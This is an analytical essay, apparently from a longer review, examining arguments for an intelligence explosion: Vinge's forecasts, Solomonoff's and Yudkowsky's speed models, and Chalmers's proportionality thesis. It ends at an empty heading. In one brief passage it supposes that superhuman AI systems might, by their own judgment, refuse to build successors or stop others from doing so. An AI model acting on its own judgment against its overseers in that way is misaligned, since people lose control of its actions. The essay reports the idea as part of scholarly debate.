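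Vinge conceded that he had no decisive argument against Hanson. He defended a milder claim, that technology in a superhuman world would be less knowable than past technology. He also described an intermediate case that he had come to find more plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person's but would draw on extraordinarily good "intuition" from vast unconscious processing. He still intuitively favoured the stronger claim, and returned to it in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), where he writes that events after the Singularity are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm.

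The mild claim is easy to accept, since it is hard to predict what someone will invent without being able to invent it. The strong claim conflicts with Vinge's own practice. In his 1993 essay, he makes several predictions about the world after the Singularity, including that superhuman minds would communicate at far higher bandwidths than speech allows and that plenty of work would remain for machines of human ability.

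#### Competition

Vinge argued that if the Singularity can happen, it will. Every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that forbids an advance merely ensures that someone else gets it first. He applied the same reasoning to safety. A machine with rules strict enough to make it safe would be less capable than one without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous machine.

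This argument explains why many groups would keep building more capable systems even if they were afraid of the result. It doesn't show that those systems would be good at improving themselves, so it doesn't support a runaway. It also assumes that rivals can't agree on limits and enforce them. Nuclear weapons offered a very large military advantage, but the nuclear powers eventually discouraged their spread, as the commentator Anders Sandberg noted in 1998. They didn't stop it entirely, and software may be harder to police than uranium. Still, the example suggests that long delays are possible despite competition. Vinge himself allowed for some human influence when he compared the Singularity to an avalanche, which small things can set off and whose starting conditions people are free to choose.

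### Signs that the Singularity is not coming

In his 1993 essay, Vinge described what people would see if he was wrong, and few advocates of an intelligence explosion have done this as concretely. The main sign would be hardware performance levelling off because nobody could automate design well enough to handle increasingly complex chips. He expected this, if it happened, to be visible in the early 2000s. Hardware would be very powerful, and signal processing might be superb, but nothing would ever "wake up". People would probably regard the period as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress, much as the biologist Gunther Stent had predicted in 1969.

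Vinge thought this might happen if the brain does far more computing than most people assumed. In August 1992, the company Thinking Machines held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. A minority of participants believed the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain's power. Most expected hardware to catch up in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute much more than people realised, which could make the computers ten billion times less powerful than the brain.

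By 2003, Vinge had decided that this passage missed the strongest argument against him, which was that engineers might get all the hardware they need and still be unable to organise it into anything superhuman. He summed this up, half seriously, as "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", which holds that the maximum effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of the hardware. Under this rule, each thousandfold improvement in hardware adds the same amount to what software can do, so exponential progress in chips would produce only linear progress in software.

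Vinge did not claim the rule was true, and he admitted he had no way to measure the effectiveness of software. Even if the rule were true, it would not by itself prevent acceleration. Suppose the percentage growth rate of hardware were proportional to the effectiveness of the software that helps design it. Hardware would then grow at a rate proportional to its own level times the logarithm of that level, and its percentage growth rate would keep rising forever. For progress to stall, the design work must also get harder with each generation, as it does in Vinge's 1993 scenario.

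Vinge's 2007 talk describes how a stall could spread. Ever larger software projects fail, some so badly that no amount of money can hide the failure. Customers see no point in faster chips that nobody can exploit, so manufacturers slow down, and Moore's Law fails even though no physical barrier stops it. Materials research then stagnates too, partly because it no longer gets new generations of computers. Software, hardware and research are linked, so a slowdown in one slows the others, just as progress in one could speed up the others in a runaway. Vinge called the result the "Age of Failed Dreams".

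He took this possibility seriously. In a message to the Extropians email list, where the open debate of 1998 took place, he ranked a very hard takeoff through finely distributed systems as the most likely outcome, followed by no Singularity at all because people never learn to manage complexity.

### The window from 2005 to 2030

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if the event occurred before 2005 or after 2030. He gave exact years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and a forecast that is always thirty years away can never be wrong. He repeated this range in 2003 and 2010.

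As of December 2026, about four years of that period remain. AI systems outdo the best human experts at some very demanding intellectual work, but none meets Vinge's 2010 standard of surpassing humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension". The essay's abstract also predicted that the technology to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, which meant by March 2023. Nobody yet knows whether this prediction came true, because it depends on whether the methods in use by then will turn out to be enough.

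Vinge's signs are easier to check than his dates. Hardware did not level off in the early 2000s for lack of automated design. He also told More in 1998 that powerful systems relying on nondeterministic, biological methods, in place of conventional software engineering, would point towards a Singularity instead of a stall. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05*, lists programming as "an exercise in training/teaching" among the forms this might take. This sign has appeared, since the leading AI systems of 2026 are neural networks that learn from examples. Vinge had feared that the limits of hand-written software might stop progress, and they did not, but this does not show that trained systems can keep improving their successors at a rising rate.

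Vinge's ranking of the routes has been less accurate. Computers have come closer to superhuman intelligence than brain implants or improved brains have, even though he expected amplifying human intelligence to be easier. But he was right that the routes would help each other, since today's AI systems learned largely from text that people put on the internet.

### What Vinge's account needs

Yudkowsky thought Vinge's idea was correct but too abstract to debate. *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (Hanson, 1998) quotes him asking for a specific model with assumptions that people could challenge. Vinge never supplied one, but his argument relies on identifiable assumptions, which differ from one part to another.

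| Claim | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Superhuman intelligence arrives | At least one route works, although all of them depend on better hardware and several on managing complex software |
| A runaway follows | The new minds are better than the existing research community at creating still better minds |
| | Faster thinking leads to better designs, and not just to more thinking of the same quality |
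| | Simulation can replace most slow tests in the real world |
| | Each generation takes less time than the last, even as design gets harder |
| Prediction fails | The new minds differ from ours in kind, and abstract reasoning can't bridge the difference |
| Nobody can prevent it | Each step towards it rewards whoever takes it, and rivals can't enforce a limit |

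## Explosions driven by speed alone

A speed explosion is a runaway in which machines think faster and faster without thinking any better. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) treats it as logically independent of an intelligence explosion and doesn't count a gain in speed alone as a gain in intelligence. A machine that only got faster would never go beyond what Vinge called weak superhumanity.

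Vinge illustrated the difference between speed and quality with a sped-up dog. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, uses a chimpanzee, which can't do in 100 years what a person does in 95. In practice, the two are still hard to separate. The AI theorist Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, points out that many AI programs give better answers the more computing they do, so a faster machine can look more intelligent if it has to answer by a deadline.

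An argument from speed requires only machines that match human researchers and a reason to expect faster hardware to lead to still faster hardware. It doesn't require a measure of intelligence or a theory of how to build better minds.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, put the argument into equations. He began with a machine about as good as a human scientist at solving problems. Within roughly ten years of the first one, he expected people to be able to build 10,000 copies, which would about match the computer science community. The price of computing was halving every four years. Solomonoff assumed that the pace of this decline was proportional to the size of the community, so adding an equal number of machines would cut the halving time to two years. His equations are:

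dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

Here c is the size of the community, including machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. R is the rate of spending on machine researchers, with R = 1 meaning enough to buy a second community in a year at the starting prices. Setting A to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, gives the four-year halving time when c = 1. Together, the equations give:

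dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the c² term dominates and growth is hyperbolic, with a growth exponent of 2. The community becomes infinite after about 4.5 years if R = 1, 11 years if R = 0.1 and 21 years if R = 0.01. Spending a hundredth as much therefore makes the wait less than five times as long.

Solomonoff guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion then, but about $100 million forty years later. Someone who spent $10 million a year from then on would reach what he called the "infinity point" after about 11 years.

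Like Ord, he took the infinity as a sign that the equations stop holding near that point, and he predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. But in his model, the community reaches ten times its original size about 14 months before the infinity point, and 100 times just six weeks before it, when the price of computing is halving every two weeks. Sandberg (2009) argues in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that a model ending in infinity may still describe the earlier growth accurately. That is a fair defence of the tenfold figure, but the hundredfold figure comes from the part of the curve where the model is least likely to hold.

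Chalmers credits Solomonoff with the argument for a speed explosion, but c in Solomonoff's equations measures the size of a community. The equations treat doubling the number of machines as equivalent to doubling their speed. Yudkowsky notes, however, that ten thousand researchers can't do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years. Like Good, Solomonoff suspected that machines would avoid this problem. In an afterthought to the paper, he wrote that a single machine with the capacity of many scientists would be far more productive than those scientists working separately.

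### Two subjective years per doubling

In Yudkowsky's essay *Staring into the Singularity* (1996), the explosion comes from faster researchers rather than more of them. Human researchers double computer speeds about every two years. If computers that match people take over the research, the first doubling still takes two years. The researchers then run twice as fast, so they do the next two years of work in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, and all the doublings together take 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … = 4 years.

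His 2008 post gives a continuous version. Let y be the subjective time elapsed, and suppose computer speed is e^y. Subjective time passes at the speed of the computers, so dy/dt = e^y. The solution is y = −ln(C − t), where C is the date at which speed becomes infinite. Speed is then 1/(C − t), which is again hyperbolic growth with an exponent of 2. If speed doubles every two subjective years, it becomes infinite after 2.9 years in this version instead of four, because the researchers benefit from each small gain immediately.

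Both versions treat Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, as a law about researchers' subjective time. Yudkowsky observes that because human researchers have always thought at the same speed, the historical record would fit a law about the number of times Mars orbits the Sun equally well. He prefers the law about researchers' time because research causes progress. But factories, money and experiments also cause progress, and they don't speed up when researchers think faster.

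In a 1998 reply to Hanson, Yudkowsky called the series an illustration of positive feedback and said that continuing the same doubling time forever was "not justified". According to Chalmers, Yudkowsky had marked the essay as obsolete by 2010 and no longer endorsed its argument from hardware trends.

### Adding quality to speed

Chalmers combines a speed explosion with an intelligence explosion. In his example, each generation of machines needs two subjective years to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10 percent more intelligent. The calendar times add up to four years, by which time both speed and intelligence have passed every finite level.

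| Generation | Calendar time to produce it | Speed | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 6.5 weeks | 32 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 34 hours | 1,024 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 2 minutes | 1 million | 6.7 |
| 49 | 0.2 microseconds | 560 trillion | 107 |

The explosion here comes mostly from the machines getting faster. If their speed stayed constant, gains of 10 percent every two years would take about 15 years to double their intelligence.

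Chalmers accepts that physics would eventually end the series, but doubts that human thought is anywhere near the physical limits. Even if speed stopped rising at a million times the human level, each generation would take about a minute, so intelligence would still grow by 10 percent a minute. A bigger problem for his example is that the machines would have to finish everything a new generation requires, including any new hardware, within that minute.

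### When the total time is finite

In both series, every generation requires the same amount of work. Suppose instead that each generation multiplies speed by s and the subjective work needed for the next one by d. If the first generation takes T years, the second takes T × d/s, the third takes T × (d/s)², and so on. These times have a finite sum only if d is less than s, and the sum is then:

total time = T/(1 − d/s)

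With T = 2 years and s = 2, the results are:

| d | Time for the second generation | Time for ten doublings | Speed becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 year | 4 years | After 4 years |
| 1.5 | 1.5 years | 7.5 years | After 8 years |
| 1.9 | 1.9 years | 16 years | After 40 years |
| 2 | 2 years | 20 years | Never |
| 2.5 | 2.5 years | 67 years | Never |

When d = 2, speed keeps doubling every two years, as it did when people were doing the research. The growth exponent is 2 − (ln d)/(ln s), which is 2 in the first row, about 1.4 in the second and 1 when d equals s.

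The two factors don't have to stay constant. According to Ord, the roboticist Hans Moravec found that speed doesn't need to grow exponentially. If every generation takes two subjective years and the nth is produced at n² times the original speed, the calendar times are 2 years, 6 months, 2.7 months and so on, which add up to 3.3 years. If the nth is produced at only n times the original speed, the total grows without limit.

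### How much harder each doubling gets

Hanson asked in November 1996 why computing power should double every two subjective years. William Kitchen replied on the same mailing list that it probably wouldn't, because the steady doubling was the result of growing effort. Chip designers already used faster computers to simulate, lay out and check their designs, and there were many more designers than before. Hanson added in 1998 that doubling times over the previous half century had not changed in proportion to the number of people working on hardware.

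These observations suggest a rough way to estimate d. If people keep thinking at the same speed and doublings keep taking two years, the work per doubling must be growing as fast as the research effort. If the effort grows by 20 percent per doubling, d is 1.2, and speed becomes infinite after five years instead of four. The effort would have to double every two years for speed never to become infinite. A count of researchers probably overstates d, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, while one faster researcher would not.

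Kitchen's point about tools is more damaging. Human designers' computers have kept getting faster relative to the designers. Minds that ran on the same chips as their tools would lose this advantage, because both would speed up together. They could partly make up for this by buying more chips as prices fell.

How much they would lose depends on how far chip design relies on faster computers. Yudkowsky guessed that giving Intel's engineers computers from ten years earlier or later would change an 18-month doubling time by only about a month. A former Intel employee disagreed in a comment on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, estimating that computers from ten years in the future would make design cycles hundreds of times faster. The commenter expected a much smaller effect on the development of manufacturing processes, which requires many physical experiments.

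Kitchen predicted that intelligent machines would shorten the doubling time, which would then stay constant. In the terms used here, d would equal s after an initial jump in speed.

### What faster thinking can't speed up

Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario assumes that sensors and robotic arms speed up along with the researchers, and that the researchers' customers and investors run on the same chips as they do. Without these assumptions, much of the work would go no faster. Silicon takes the same time to heat and cool however fast the engineer thinks. To researchers running at 1,000 times human speed, a three-month production run would feel like 250 years, and so would waiting three months for a human customer to place an order.

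How long a setback lasts also depends on whether researchers spend it thinking or waiting for physical tests. Yudkowsky imagines chip technology stalling until researchers make a breakthrough that takes them ten years. At 64 times human speed, ten years of thinking would take eight weeks. But if the researchers spend those years waiting for test results, the stall still lasts ten years.

Even short delays matter once everything else is fast. If three months of the original two-year cycle can't be shortened, ten doublings take six years instead of four, and the pace approaches a limit of one doubling every three months. That is still a sixteenfold gain every year, but speed no longer reaches infinity in a finite time. If a full year of the cycle is fixed, ten doublings take 12 years and the limit is one doubling a year, only twice the pace that people managed without help.

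Faster researchers could reduce some of these delays by simulating experiments or designing quicker factories, although building the first of those factories would still require the old equipment.

### The view from inside and outside

Hutter asks who would notice a speed explosion. He imagines a virtual world whose inhabitants are software, where all new computing power goes into speeding everything up evenly. The inhabitants' thoughts would speed up as much as their surroundings, so nothing inside would seem different to them. If they could see out, the real world would appear to slow down. If their speed grew hyperbolically, the real world would eventually seem to stop, and they would live through an endless future in a finite amount of outside time.

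Outside observers would see the inhabitants speed up until nobody could follow them. For a while, the observers could record events and replay them in slow motion, but they would fall further behind. Later they could measure only crude statistical properties, and the activity might look like random noise. Hutter concludes that an intelligence explosion might not be observable from inside or outside.

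That conclusion fits a sealed world better than one that depends on new hardware. In Hutter's own scenario, the inhabitants send designs for better computers to factories outside. They would notice that each delivery seemed to take longer than the last. The people outside could count the new computers and measure their speed, even if they couldn't understand what the computers were doing.

Hutter also considers what happens if only the thinker speeds up. Such a thinker gets less new information per hour of thought but has more time to consider each piece, which should lead to better decisions. This would help researchers who were waiting for an experiment, since they could plan the next one carefully. But Hutter suspects there may be a limit to how much anyone can do with a fixed amount of information. Once the researchers reached it, extra speed would only make the wait feel longer.

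### What a speed explosion needs

- Machines have to be able to do all the research that faster hardware requires. Solomonoff thought a general theory of problem solving was the most critical bottleneck, and Chalmers also saw software as a bigger obstacle than hardware.
- The researchers must run on the hardware they improve, so that each gain speeds up their own work. In Solomonoff's version, someone must instead keep buying more machine researchers as prices fall.
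- The work needed for each generation has to grow by a smaller factor than speed does.
- Manufacturing, experiments and other delays must shrink along with thinking time. For a very large but finite speed-up, it is enough if they take up a small part of the original cycle.
- Hardware must have a lot of room to improve. Solomonoff pointed out that progress had continued only because radically new technologies kept arriving, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits. For the ones nobody had discovered yet, he admitted, he had only "a faith based on performance of the past".

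## Chalmers's argument and the proportionality thesis

Good inferred an intelligence explosion directly from the idea that machines could design better machines. Chalmers broke this inference into premises and added a missing one about how design ability rises with intelligence. He wanted anyone who rejects the conclusion to have to say which step they reject.

He defines three levels. *AI* is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. *AI+* is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. *AI++*, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

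1. Machines will reach the level of AI within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. AI++ will therefore arrive within the sum of these three periods.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, and he qualifies every step with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research. Lacking the ability does not count as a defeater. If it did, the conclusion would be almost trivial, because it would amount to predicting superintelligence unless something prevents it.

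These time frames are cautious. In 2010, Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one-half and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades. Hanson, who contributed to a symposium on the paper, thought the conclusion was too weak to matter because rising IQ scores and cultural development would eventually produce the same result. Chalmers replied in 2012 that a rise of three IQ points per decade adds only 90 points in 300 years, which would match AI+ at best.

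### Reaching human level

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The emulation argument is that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to simulate it closely enough to approximate its behaviour, and that the simulation would be AI. The evolutionary argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster.

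Chalmers avoids most disputes about thinking machines by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block argued that a perfect imitation of a brain might still lack a mind, but a mindless system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world just as much. The physicist Roger Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that an AI doesn't have to be an ordinary computer, so engineers could build those processes into it. The objection he takes most seriously is that something non-physical helps to drive the brain, though he sees little evidence for it.

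By 2012 Chalmers relied mainly on emulation. Carl Shulman and Bostrom had pointed out a selection effect in the evolutionary argument. Anyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves must live somewhere it did evolve, even if this took extraordinary luck, so our existence is weak evidence that it is easy. Chalmers's rough timetable for emulation allowed until the end of this century to simulate individual brain cells and their connections, another century for the remaining details, and a third century for a body and its surroundings. This timetable is enough for the premise as he states it, but it doesn't support forecasts measured in decades.

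### Extendible methods

The second premise depends on how people make the first AI. Chalmers calls a method *extendible* if it is easy to improve and the improvements yield more intelligent systems. He argues that if AI comes from an extendible method, people will soon extend the method and get AI+.

Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence all the time, but it is not obviously extendible, because getting better at reproducing doesn't make children more intelligent. Genetic engineering might change that. Brain emulation has the same problem, because once a simulation is accurate, further accuracy only makes it a more faithful copy of the same mind. By contrast, Chalmers expects direct programming, machine learning and artificial evolution to be extendible, since people can usually improve a program, a learning algorithm or an evolutionary process once it works.

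This condition leaves several routes open, but it rules out any method that can only reproduce human intelligence, unless that method leads to another that can go further. Emulation could lead to such a method, for instance if large groups of emulated researchers ran on fast hardware and worked on machine learning. Brain enhancement could skip the first premise, because Chalmers counts people with sufficiently powerful brain implants as AI+. He suspects that their biological parts would eventually hold them back, making enhancement a first stage at best.

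The designers don't have to understand intelligence either. Igor Aleksander, another contributor to the symposium, argued that building something more intelligent than a person would require complete self-knowledge. Chalmers replied that learning and evolution can produce intelligence without it, perhaps by a path quite different from ours.

*The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) quotes the computer scientist Toby Walsh's objection that arguments like this confuse the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at it. Walsh's example is Chalmers's remark that people who produce AI by machine learning could probably soon improve the learning algorithm. But in the second premise people make the improvements, and they would already have shown they were quite good at this by building the AI. Walsh's distinction matters more for the third premise, where the machines have to make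 the improvements.

The second premise also has a gap that Chalmers doesn't discuss. He writes that the rest of the argument for it follows from the definition of an extendible method, but the definition implies only that the extended system will be more intelligent than the original. The original may be no more intelligent than an average person, while AI+ has to surpass the most intelligent people. In 2012 he added that a small, finite amount of extendibility is enough for this step, which is true only if the first AI starts near the top of the human range. The gap is probably not serious, since it would be a strange coincidence if every promising method stalled between average and outstanding human intelligence.

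### A 10 percent gain, repeated

The third premise is that slightly superhuman machines will lead to vastly superhuman ones. It rests on the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems.

Suppose people have intelligence 1 and the best machine they can build has intelligence 1.1. The thesis implies that this machine's best design is at least 10 percent better than theirs, so it can build a machine with intelligence of at least 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. The same reasoning applies to each successor, so intelligence is at least 1.1ⁿ after n generations. If AI++ requires 100 times human intelligence, which is Chalmers's illustrative figure, it arrives by the 49th generation.

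The thesis requires more intelligent designers to surpass themselves by at least as large a percentage as less intelligent designers can, which is a stronger condition than just producing better designs. Chalmers describes how this might fail, with a gain of 10 percent leading to one of 5 percent, then 2.5 percent, and so on. The table gives the results for this case and for two milder ones, with intelligence starting at 1 and a first gain of 10 percent.

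| Each percentage gain, compared with the last | After 10 generations | After 49 generations | Eventual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 2.6 | 107 | None |
| 1 percent smaller | 2.5 | 42 | About 17,000 |
| 5 percent smaller | 2.2 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Half as large | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Chalmers's argument doesn't require strict proportionality. In the second row, intelligence still passes 100 times the human level, although it takes 65 generations instead of 49. Even if each percentage gain were 2 percent smaller than the last, intelligence would eventually reach about 130 times the human level. If each were 5 percent smaller, it would never get beyond about seven times.

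Chalmers himself weakens the thesis in similar ways. It is enough if each AI of one kind can produce a better one of the same kind for, say, 100 generations, so the thesis doesn't have to hold for every possible system or forever.

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected in the symposium that a series of ever smaller improvements may approach a limit. Chalmers answered that he had defined each successor as exceeding its creator by at least a fixed amount, so the improvements in his argument can't shrink in this way. This is logically correct, but McDermott's doubt still applies, because the definition doesn't show that each machine can create such a successor.

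### How long the generations take

The proportionality thesis concerns the best system a designer can create, however long the work takes. A machine that took a century to produce a successor 10 percent more intelligent would still satisfy it. How quickly intelligence increases therefore depends on a separate assumption about how long each generation takes.

| Time per generation | Growth in a year | Time for 49 generations |
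|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 0.5 percent | 980 years |
| 1 year | 10 percent | 49 years |
| 1 month | 214 percent | 4 years |
| 1 week | 142-fold | 11 months |

Growth is exponential in every row, but most people would see only the last two as an explosion. Chalmers acknowledges that his induction doesn't establish the "soon after" claim. He adds the premise that AI+ will run on much faster hardware than the human brain, which should make the later steps much quicker than the first.

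If people took 70 years to build the first AI+ and the remaining 48 generations had to fit into 30 years, each generation would have to take about seven and a half months, less than a hundredth of the time people needed. Faster hardware might make this speed-up possible if research were all thinking, but it would shorten building and testing much less.

A fixed speed advantage shortens every generation by the same factor, so growth remains exponential. Growth can reach infinity at a finite date, as in Chalmers's four-year example, only if the generations keep getting shorter. Ord proved that larger gains can't make up for generations that shorten too slowly.

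### An explosion without a measure of intelligence

Some researchers deny that intelligence is a single property that people and machines can have more or less of. Chalmers restates the argument so that it doesn't depend on such a property. He replaces intelligence with two cognitive capacities, G and H.

G is a *self-amplifying* capacity, which means that people can create systems with more of it than they have, and that any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the level of G that a system can create. Chalmers's example is programming ability. If people can build a better programmer than themselves, and better programmers can build proportionately better ones, the induction works for G as it did for intelligence.

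H is some other capacity that people care about, such as the ability to do science or make peace. Chalmers requires only that a large enough increase in G always brings some further increase in H, and that no level of H is out of reach. This is easier to defend than the claim that H rises in proportion to G, but the explosion in H could then be very slow. Suppose G and H both start at 1, and H rises by one unit each time G grows tenfold. If G grows 10 percent per generation, H would take 25 generations to double and almost 2,400 to grow a hundredfold.

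The link can also be indirect. A brilliant designer may be no happier than a poor one but still be better at creating happy systems, so happiness could increase if such designers chose to create them.

This version removes the need to show that general intelligence makes someone a good designer, because G can be design ability itself. It also shows that the process could start below human level, from a system that is poor at most things but good at improving itself. Chalmers knew of no clear example of such a system. The closest was the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is useful. Schmidhuber argued in the symposium that such machines were well on the way to an intelligence explosion. Chalmers replied that the lag between the theory and any working version made him hesitate.

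Hutter thinks Chalmers "cleverly circumvents" having to define intelligence, but complains that the result doesn't show what a society of superintelligent beings would be like. Chalmers's approach also leaves the problem of scale, since someone still has to decide what counts as 10 percent more programming ability.

### Turing and the average person

Chalmers offers little evidence for the proportionality thesis. He expects a 10 percent increase in intelligence to lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, so the next increase would probably be well above 10 percent. As support, he compares Turing, who designed a computer, with an average human, who designed nothing of importance, even though he regards the difference in their design ability as relatively small.

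Thorstad calls this the observational argument and makes two objections. One is that it relies on evidence from a single moment. Skeptics of an explosion can accept that returns were high in the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. They deny that returns will stay high through a long process of self-improvement.

The other objection is that Chalmers treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing. The thesis is about what more intelligent designers can do, but the example compares a better designer with a worse one, and a more intelligent designer isn't always a better one.

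Chalmers could seemingly avoid this problem by using the version with G and speaking only of design ability, not intelligence. Thorstad anticipates this reply. It would require a small difference in the designers' design ability to produce a large difference in their machines' design ability, and it isn't obvious that Turing's machines had any. It also isn't obvious that the difference between Turing and an average person was small, and Turing's achievements are good evidence that it was large.

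Thorstad's second objection is decisive against the example, which has two further weaknesses. First, comparing a computer with nothing makes the gap in results look as large as one likes. If one person can just jump across a ditch and another just can't, their results are very different, but it doesn't follow that the first could clear a ditch twice as wide. Second, Turing's machines were far less capable than Turing, so they aren't evidence about whether a designer can build something more capable than itself, which is the first step of the induction.

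The objection about sampling one moment is more limited, because it removes a reason to believe the thesis without showing that the thesis is false. Even a much longer record might not show whether it is true. In the table of shrinking gains, the first three rows are still close after ten generations, at 2.6, 2.5 and 2.2, although one has no limit and another stops at 7. Chalmers has less to prove because he restricts his claim to 100 generations, but he still has only one observation to support conclusions about a chain of dozens of machines. Thorstad argues separately, and in general terms, that returns would fall because discoveries get harder and bottlenecks arise.

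#### Chalmers's concessions

In 2010 Chalmers claimed only a prima facie case for the thesis. He called it the most crucial assumption in the argument and named diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. In 2012 he wrote that the success of his arguments might depend largely on this thesis and on the structure of the space of possible minds. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 contributions to the symposium had focused on the thesis.

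Chalmers's reply also includes an argument that a teacher in a Berkeley audience suggested to him. Suppose we teach someone to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of teaching, so this superteacher could teach even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone would believe this, although the argument has the same form as Good's. Chalmers suggests that proportionality may fail for teaching, because a teacher who is 10 percent better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who are 10 percent better, and the brain's capacity may bring diminishing returns. He notes that AI design may differ in these respects. It may well, since designers can change a machine's capacity, while teachers can't change a brain's. But establishing this difference requires facts about AI beyond the form of the argument.

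Chalmers has a fallback in case the proportionality thesis fails. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses in the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. He thinks the gap between this being and us would be at least comparable to the gap between humans and dogs, though perhaps not as large as the gap between humans and mice. The being would need far more speed and many more minds, but no better ideas than people have. Five years is about 160 million seconds, so even with hundreds of minds, it would have to run about 160 million times as fast as the original project. The fallback therefore depends on a very demanding assumption about hardware instead of an assumption about design.

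*Rebooting the singularity*, a forum post about a paper written with Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, presents a more modest retreat. The paper separates a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety but has much better arguments behind it. It also defends strong growth using evidence from machine learning. Accepting the weak version would make the proportionality thesis less important, because a short period of rapid progress doesn't require gains to hold up for dozens of generations.

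### Obstacles and defeaters

Chalmers classifies the ways an explosion might fail to happen by how they affect the argument. He uses "defeater" only for motivational and situational causes, and calls structural ones "obstacles".

| Kind | Examples | Effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Human intelligence is near the upper limit; people can't build anything better than themselves; returns diminish | A premise is false |
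| Motivational | People or AI+ systems don't want to create successors, or stop others from doing so | The ability exists but nobody uses it |
| Situational | War, a disaster, or a shortage of energy or money | The ability exists but circumstances block it |

He adds a further obstacle, which is that the capacity that explodes might have little connection with anything people care about.

Chalmers considers a nearby upper limit on intelligence to be an implausible structural obstacle, because it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach the top. Another structural obstacle is that designers might get stuck at a local maximum, a design that no small change can improve even though much better designs exist. Chalmers replies that possible minds can vary in an enormous number of ways, which leaves many paths upward, and that designers can also use "hill-leaping", going straight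 to a promising design they see some distance away. The hill-leaping reply is fair if designers can recognise such a design without first building everything in between.

Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind, and Hutter agrees but doesn't think they are very likely. People might lose their enthusiasm as AI+ comes closer, or governments might forbid it. When Chalmers raised the possibility of a government ban with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, the consensus was that the United States would not prevent AI+, because that would make a foreign power more likely to create it first. AI+ systems might also decide that creating more intelligent successors was against their own interests.

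One AI+ that strongly valued creating greater AI+ might be enough to overcome such reluctance if it came first, but other AI+ systems might be able to stop it if it came later. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed building an "AI Nanny" to prevent further attempts to build AI+ until people understood the risks. Chalmers worried that a nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so a more intelligent system would probably exist by the time the nanny was ready.

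As for situational defeaters, Chalmers can't rule out a catastrophe. He accepts that most feedback loops in nature stop because they run out of resources, but expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of AI+.

Chalmers's classification is also least clear when it comes to resources. He admits that a shortage could count either as a defeater, a circumstance that blocks an ability, or as a sign that the ability was never there, and he thinks the choice makes little difference. It matters more than he suggests, because if a lack of computing power for experiments counts as a defeater, the argument can hold even if such shortages always stop the process early, but we can then infer much less from its conclusion about what will happen.

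### What Chalmers's account needs

1. People can build human-level AI, by emulating the brain or in some other way.
2. The method they use is extendible, or soon leads to one that is, and it extends past the most intelligent human.
3. The first AI+ can design a successor that surpasses it by a worthwhile margin.
4. That margin holds up, or shrinks only very slowly, over dozens of generations. With a first gain of 10 percent and a target of 100 times human intelligence, each gain can be at most about 2 percent smaller than the last.
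5. Generations are short. For the last step to take decades, each can last a few months on average, and for infinite growth in finite time they must keep getting shorter.
6. The capacity that grows brings other important capacities with it, at a useful rate.
7. People and machines both want to continue, nobody stops them, and they don't run out of resources or suffer a disaster first.

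## Returns on reinvested intelligence in Yudkowsky and Bostrom

Chalmers assumed that more intelligent designers produce proportionately more intelligent designs. Yudkowsky and Bostrom examined more closely how large this return might be. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) considers a mind that invests cognitive work in more or faster computers or better algorithms, which then do further cognitive work. He asks how much the mind gets back and how soon it can reinvest. A year later, Bostrom put a similar idea into an equation simple enough that readers can change an assumption and see how the result changes.

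### The chain reaction

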